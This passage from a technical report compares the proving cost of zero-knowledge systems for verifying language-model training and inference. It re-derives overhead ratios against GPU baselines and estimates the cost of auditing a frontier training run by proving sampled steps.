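| VeriLoRA 7B, 64 tokens | 38 s | 5.4 ms | 5.4 ms |
| VeriLoRA 7B, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| VeriLoRA 13B, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 25 ms | 25 ms |

ZKAudit's step takes 94 seconds per million parameters, close to Kaizen's figure. The LoRA steps in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cannot be included in this comparison because the paper doesn't name its model.

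By this measure, Kaizen takes more than 2,000 times as long per parameter as VeriLoRA on the 7B model with 2,048 tokens. Much of the difference comes from LoRA. VeriLoRA's proof covers all 7 billion parameters in the forward pass, but the step changes only a tiny fraction of them. At rank 8, a common choice, LoRA on the value projections would train about 2.1 million parameters. At that count, the 7B step takes about 120 seconds per million trained parameters, more than Kaizen's 87.

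Full training also requires a gradient and an update for every weight, so neither figure can be used to predict the time to prove it. At VeriLoRA's rate for weight commitments, each new tensor the size of the 7B model would add 232 seconds, not counting any lookups for rounding.

The comparison between zkDL and Kaizen is tempting because both networks have about 10 million parameters, and one prover uses curves while the other uses hashes. Per sample, Kaizen takes more than 3,000 times as long. But this isn't the price of quantum safety:

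- Kaizen's proof also checks the proof of all previous steps, while zkDL proves a single step.
- VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, it uses each weight about 15 times on average. A network of ordinary linear layers uses each weight once per sample.
- zkDL runs on a GPU and proves its layers in parallel. A faster implementation of Kaizen's protocol could narrow the gap without any change to its cryptography.

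Time per token also varies with input length. VeriLoRA's 7B step takes 0.59 seconds per token with 64 tokens, 0.15 with 512 and 0.12 with 2,048. It falls because the fixed time for opening the weights is spread over more tokens. It cannot keep falling, because the number of attention scores per token grows with input length. Extrapolating from short inputs would therefore overestimate the time per token at 2,048 tokens, and extrapolating from 2,048 tokens would probably underestimate it for much longer inputs.

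A better unit would be the number of values the prover commits to and looks up, since these operations account for much of the computation in a sumcheck-based prover. Published tests rarely report this number. For now, a trainer estimating the proving time and memory for a new model should start from a system with the same kind of step and a similar input length, and scale each part of the proof separately.

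### Hash-based provers for large language models

Solberg's results with Sable show that a hash-based prover can run a large language model from start to finish, although Xia and colleagues found none with public code that could do so.

Song's FlashProve-Next appears to use a hash-based commitment, but it proves only a random sample of the model's operations. For one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, with 315 samples, the prover took 3,878 seconds and used 21 GiB of host memory, and the proof was 150 MB. A separate setup proof for the model took about an hour and added 353 MB.

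Hash-based weight commitments aren't automatically faster in practice, although the earlier estimates favored them. FlashProve-Next committed to about 6 million parameters per second with hashes, while *zkLLMPoT* committed to 7 to 8 million per second with an elliptic curve. These rates aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve-Next stores two versions of the weights and keeps its memory use very low, and the hardware may differ.

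Polyhedra advertises that its Expander prover takes 150 seconds per token for Llama-3.1 8B on a single CPU thread. The company does not say which commitment scheme it used, so the figure can't count as a hash-based result.

All of these systems prove inference. Kaizen's VGG-11 test remains the best measurement of proving a complete gradient step with hash-based commitments. Its network has about 700 times fewer parameters than the smaller model in Xia and colleagues' VeriLoRA tests.

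## The gap between proving training and running it

Published overhead ratios for language-model provers range from 24 to 11,100. Much of this spread comes from the normal running time used as the baseline, which is easy to get wrong.

### Checking the normal running time

Counting operations gives a lower limit on the time a training step takes without proving. Each weight requires about two operations per token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and two more in the backward pass to compute dX. Full training requires another two to compute dW. LLaMA-2-7B has 6.7 billion weights, so a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens takes 4 × 6.7 billion × 2,048, or about 5.5 × 10¹³ operations. Attention scores add less than 10%. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so the step takes at least 0.18 seconds.

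Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA's 253-second proof of such a step takes 11,100 times as long as the step itself. The step would then take 23 milliseconds, which would require almost eight times the card's peak speed. For 64 tokens, they report a proving time of 38 seconds and a ratio of 5,000, which imply a step of 7.6 milliseconds. That is also too short, because a step of any length has to read all the weights twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. At 16 bits per weight, that is 27 GB, which takes about 14 milliseconds to read from the card's memory.

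A single layer would fit these times. It has about 202 million weights and needs at least 5.3 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens, and ordinary PyTorch code often runs well below peak speed. So the baseline probably covers one of the model's 32 layers.

The choice of baseline changes the ratio for the same 253-second proof by a factor of almost 50:

| Normal time of a step | Basis | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
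| 0.023 s | implied by the published ratio | 11,100 |
| 0.18 s | whole model at the A100's peak speed | 1,400 |
| 0.38 s | twice a measured forward pass | 660 |
| 1.12 s | timing by VeriLoRA's developers | 230 |

The third row is the most realistic. It uses a forward pass that Xia and colleagues ran in 0.19 seconds, at 46% of peak speed, and a LoRA step does about twice as much work as that pass. The timing in the last row may be for a different input length. VeriLoRA reports an overhead of about three orders of magnitude, but its times for a 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds with the proof and 0.89 without, give a ratio of 137.

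### One layer or the whole model

The published ratios of proving time to normal running time for zkLLM, the curve-based inference prover, are instead too low, because they compare proving one layer with running the whole model. Xia and colleagues report ratios of 341 for 1,024 tokens and 249 for 2,048. The proofs took 33.6 and 47.8 seconds, so the normal runs took about 0.10 and 0.19 seconds. At peak speed, running 2,048 tokens would take under 3 milliseconds for one layer and 88 milliseconds for the whole model, so the normal running times must be for the whole model. The proof covers only one layer, and Xia and colleagues multiply its time by 32 to estimate 25.5 minutes for the whole model. Multiplying the ratios by 32 as well gives about 10,900 and 8,000.

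Even these ratios may be too low. The version of zkLLM tested doesn't tie the proof to the actual weight values, so a prover could change the weights and still pass. A complete proof would take longer.

Sun and colleagues reported a much shorter time with zkLLM, 620 seconds for the whole 7B model, which is a ratio of 3,200 with the same baseline. Xia and colleagues describe their result as about 1.9 times zkLLM's published time, but they compare it with the 803 seconds for the 13B model. Their result is 2.5 times the 7B time.

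In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the ratio of proving time to running time also fell as models grew. They proved a forward pass of OPT-125M in 73.9 seconds and one of OPT-13B, which has about 100 times as many weights, in 713 seconds. If the forward passes ran at the A100's peak speed, the ratios would be 45,000 and 4,200. The ratio falls because much of the prover's work grows with the number of intermediate values, and a wider model does more multiplications for each value.

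VeriLoRA's 253-second proof may also cover only one layer. Xia and colleagues call it a fine-tuning step on a 7B model, and its time is close to those that VeriLoRA's developers published for whole models. Three details fit a single layer better:

- VeriLoRA spent 11.5 seconds opening the frozen weights, and zkLLM spent about 12 seconds on openings for one layer.
- The 13B model has 40 layers instead of 32, but opening its weights took only 8% longer.
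- A fine-tuning step includes a forward pass, yet 253 seconds is only a sixth of the 25.5 minutes estimated for zkLLM's forward pass on the same type of GPU.

If the proof covers one layer, proving the whole step would take about 2.2 hours, and VeriLoRA's times per parameter and per token would also be 32 times as high. The published ratio of 11,100 would then be valid for a layer running at about a quarter of peak speed. These points make the one-layer reading somewhat more likely, but only checking the code could settle it.

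| Proof for 2,048 tokens, 7B model | Ratio to measured speed | Ratio to peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, developers' time | 3,200 | 7,000 |
| zkLLM, 2026 measurement × 32 layers | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| VeriLoRA, if the proof covers the whole model | 660 | 1,400 |
| VeriLoRA, if the proof covers one layer | 21,000 | 46,000 |

### Comparisons with generating text

The lowest published ratio is for *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a prover for generated text. It proves a model's entire reply at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token. The reported rates on one machine are 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Distributing the proof over many machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855. Xia and colleagues came close to another single-machine result, measuring 57 tokens per minute where the developers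 had reported 64.

According to Xia and colleagues, DeepProve's developers put its overhead at between 24 and about 1,000 times. The overhead is much higher against a GPU baseline. On an A100, DeepProve needed 1,278 seconds for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, about 700,000 times the 1.8 milliseconds the card would take to run the forward pass at peak speed. A model this small would run far below peak speed, but the ratio would still be in the tens of thousands.

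The low figures probably come from comparing a CPU prover with a CPU that generates one token at a time. Generating this way uses hardware inefficiently because the machine has to read all the weights for each new token, whereas training processes thousands of tokens per read. A prover can also handle all the tokens of a finished reply together, so proving looks faster relative to generation than it would relative to training.

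### Estimating the effect of a switch to hashes

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up part of a computation. If the part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. For example, the GPU prover Chimera runs sumcheck 7.96 times as fast as before, but Xia and colleagues put the gain for the complete proof at 1.27 to 1.64 times. By the formula, sumcheck accounted for only 24% to 45% of the original time.

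The same formula gives a rough estimate for a hash-based version of VeriLoRA. Openings took 46.7% of the 7B proof time for 64 tokens and 26.1% for 2,048. The estimates in the table first remove all the opening time, then divide the remaining time by 2, 4 and 8 to represent a smaller field. The ratios are for 2,048 tokens and use the normal time of 0.38 seconds.

| Assumption | Proof, 64 tokens | Proof, 2,048 tokens | Ratio, whole-model reading | Ratio, one-layer reading |
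|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA as measured | 38 s | 253 s | 660 | 21,000 |
| Openings take no time | 20 s | 187 s | 490 | 16,000 |
| Field work also 2 times faster | 10 s | 93 s | 240 | 7,800 |
| Field work also 4 times faster | 5.1 s | 47 s | 120 | 3,900 |
| Field work also 8 times faster | 2.5 s | 23 s | 61 | 1,900 |

These are estimates, not measurements of a hash-based prover. The rows for 2x and 4x speedups are the most plausible, because a small field cuts memory traffic by a factor of about 2 to 3. In the Expander test, however, the whole prover became only about 1.5 times as fast. VeriLoRA's commitments to lookup inverses could speed up by much more than 4x.

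The table leaves out the time needed for hash-based commitments. At the estimated A100 rate of 3.3 milliseconds for 2²⁴ elements, encoding and hashing 92 billion values would take about 18 seconds. This is an upper estimate for VeriLoRA's data, and including it would raise the whole-model ratio in the last row from 61 to 108. A smaller field speeds up data transfers only if the prover also moves less data. If transfers take 8% of the time and stay the same, the overall speedup in that row falls from 10.8 to 6.2 times.

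Amdahl's law also assumes that improvements don't interfere with one another. Xia and colleagues made four software changes to zkLLM. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping data on the GPU saved another 1.3. But a different MSM method added 1.3 seconds and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2, so the total only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

Switching to hash-based proofs would therefore realistically make the prover perhaps three to five times faster at 2,048 tokens. The prover would still take over a hundred times as long as the training step, even if VeriLoRA's proof covers the whole model.

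### Provers on AI hardware

Larger gains might come from tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply low-precision matrices, which most provers leave idle. TensorZKP, a 2026 prover, builds field multiplication out of low-precision matrix products and expresses sumcheck and encoding as matrix products. It combines HyperPlonk, a general-purpose proof system, with Brakedown's hash-based commitment. Xia and colleagues report in their review that it is 36.2 times as fast as a prover that uses only the GPU's ordinary cores and 955 times as fast as a CPU.

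If everything in VeriLoRA except openings ran 36 times faster and openings took no time, the ratio would fall from 660 to about 14, or from 21,000 to about 430. But TensorZKP's tests include no neural network, and its listed improvements cover sumcheck, encoding and field arithmetic, but not lookups, which took 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's time. If lookups became only twice as fast, they alone would take at least 34 seconds for 2,048 tokens and keep the whole-model ratio near 90 or higher.

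BatchZK, another GPU prover with a hash-based commitment, produces 9.52 proofs per second for a convolutional network by working on many proofs at once. This increases the number of proofs per hour without making any single proof faster. A trainer could benefit because once the weights before and after every step are fixed, different machines can prove different steps in parallel.

### Attestable's 53 tokens per second

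The fastest published rate for a large model is Attestable's August 2026 result on one H100 GPU, for Gemma 4 31B with a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the rate rose to 77 with four sequences of 4,000 tokens. Verification took 157 to 648 milliseconds on a CPU.

The deployment guide for vLLM, a program for running language models, lists Gemma 4 31B as a dense model, so every token uses all of its weights. A forward pass therefore takes about 62 billion operations per token. At 53 tokens per second, the prover certifies 3.3 × 10¹² operations per second. The H100's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the overhead ratio is 300, or 210 for the four shorter sequences. Attestable's matrix products use 8-bit integers, which the card processes twice as fast, so the ratios against the 8-bit peak are 600 and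 410.

Measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, this overhead is more than 20 times lower than zkLLM's 7,000. The larger model explains part of the difference, because overhead falls with size, but probably not all of it.

Attestable is selling this technology, and outsiders can't yet check the result. As noze points out, the company calls its figures "alpha results", doesn't name its proof system, and had published nothing that would let others repeat the test. It claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers. Quantum resistance suggests a hash-based system, but proofs based on lattices, a different kind of mathematical problem, may also resist quantum computers. The figure is reason to expect much lower overheads for inference, but it is weak evidence about hash-based proofs specifically.

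### Reasons the advantage might not carry over

Curve-based provers also gain from better hardware. Of the custom chip designs that Xia and colleagues review, zkSpeed runs a curve-based prover 801 times faster than a CPU, and NoCap runs a hash-based one 586 times faster. The CPUs and tasks differ, so we can't tell from these figures which approach gains more. But because both gain, comparing a hash-based prover on new hardware with a curve-based prover on old hardware would exaggerate the benefit of hashing.

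Existing AI chips may favor hash-based commitments more clearly. On Google's TPUs, MORPH performs the transforms used for encoding up to 10 times as fast as an earlier GPU program, but only matches the GPU on MSMs. A trainer who wants to reuse training hardware for proofs would therefore gain more from a hash-based commitment. Both approaches use sumcheck, so better large-field arithmetic on tensor cores would narrow the difference again.

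Small fields gain some of their speed by giving up accuracy. Sun and colleagues scaled numbers by 2¹⁶ in a 255-bit field, and the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B rose by only 0.2%, from 7.036 to 7.049. Solberg's prover, which uses a 31-bit field, raised the perplexity of a different model by 8.3%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a large field makes it easier to keep more digits.

This matters more for gradients than for inference because gradients involve long sums over the batch, and 8-bit training may need second copies of tensors. A fast inference prover could therefore lose part of its advantage in training.

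Full training also requires committing to new weights, but this is a small part of the work when batches are large. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and a batch of 4.2 million tokens, X and dY together have 34 billion entries, while W′ and dW have only 34 million. Inference results could therefore carry over better to large-scale pretraining than to full fine-tuning with small batches, though no one has published a test of this.

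### A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Llama 3.1 405B as their example of a frontier training run. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. The run would last 27 days at peak speed and 59 days at 46% of peak, the speed behind the measured baseline above.

The next table multiplies those 59 days by the overhead ratios. Its last column shows how many H100s it would take to finish the proofs in the same 59 days.

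| Basis for the ratio | Ratio | Proving time on the same cluster | H100s to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA with hashes and field work 4 times faster, whole-model reading | 120 | 19 years | 2 million |
| Attestable's single-sequence rate | 140 | 22 years | 2.3 million |
| VeriLoRA as measured, whole-model reading | 660 | 107 years | 11 million |
| VeriLoRA with hashes and field work 4 times faster, one-layer reading | 3,900 | 630 years | 64 million |
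| VeriLoRA as measured, one-layer reading | 21,000 | 3,400 years | 340 million |
| Published estimate for training | 500,000 | 81,000 years | 8 billion |

Attestable's ratio is 140 here instead of 300 because the baseline is a cluster running at 46% of peak speed.

These numbers are extrapolated from much smaller models, and all but the last are based on proofs of inference or LoRA. The true ratio for a 405-billion-parameter model could be lower, because its layers are wider. Longer inputs would raise the ratio, because there would be more attention scores to prove for each token. The table also assumes that all the GPUs can share the proving work perfectly.

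The estimate of 500,000 comes from Baker and colleagues, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as the prevailing view. The measured provers beat that estimate by a factor of roughly 24 to 760, depending on what VeriLoRA's proof covers. But even in the most favorable row, proving would take more than a hundred times the original cluster, so proving every step of a frontier run isn't practical with current systems.

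### Proving only sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues respond to this problem by proving only a random sample of the steps. Their proposal works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. At every step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six tensors in each layer. A device that the auditor installs or can authenticate also hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder for the trainer to invent a run that never happened.
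3. The auditor fixes this record and then chooses steps at random. The trainer reloads the stored weights, reruns those steps and proves that the results match the published hashes.

Xia and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase comes from making the computation reproducible, and hashing adds 0.5–1.5%. Storing the weights for the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, which they consider negligible at this scale. They also cite results in which a related method by Jin and colleagues slowed training by 11–36%. That method commits to data during fine-tuning and checks samples on trusted hardware.

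The 2–10% covers only the work done during training, not the work of proving the selected steps, so it can't be compared directly with the factor of 500,000.

Sampling reduces the number of steps to prove but does not make any of those proofs cheaper. If a run has N steps and the auditor selects k, the proving work equals k/N times the overhead ratio, measured in training runs. For 300 steps out of a million, the result is:

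| Overhead ratio per step | Total proving work |
|---|---|
| 120 | 4% of the training run |
| 660 | 20% of the training run |
| 21,000 | 6 training runs |
| 500,000 | 150 training runs |

A lower ratio for each step therefore still helps, because the auditor can check more steps for the same money. Their design also samples entries within each selected step, which reduces the work further. But it can't use the sumcheck shortcut, so its ratio for a fully proved step could be much higher than VeriLoRA's.

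Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee than proving every step. If the trainer falsified 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would catch at least one of them with 95% probability. If the trainer falsified a single step out of a million, for example to swap in different weights, the probability would be 0.03%. Catching that step with 95% probability would require proving 950,000 steps, which removes almost all the saving.

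Under this approach, the trainer commits at every step but needs few proofs, so commitment speed matters more. For LLaMA-2-7B and 2,048 tokens, six tensors per layer contain 1.6 billion values in total. By the earlier A100 estimates, KZG commitments to them would take about 1.6 seconds, about four times as long as the 0.38-second training step. Encoding and hashing them would take about 0.3 seconds. A hash tree without encoding, as in the proposal, would take less than 0.1 seconds, but the later proof would have to include the hashes that connect each checked value to the root.
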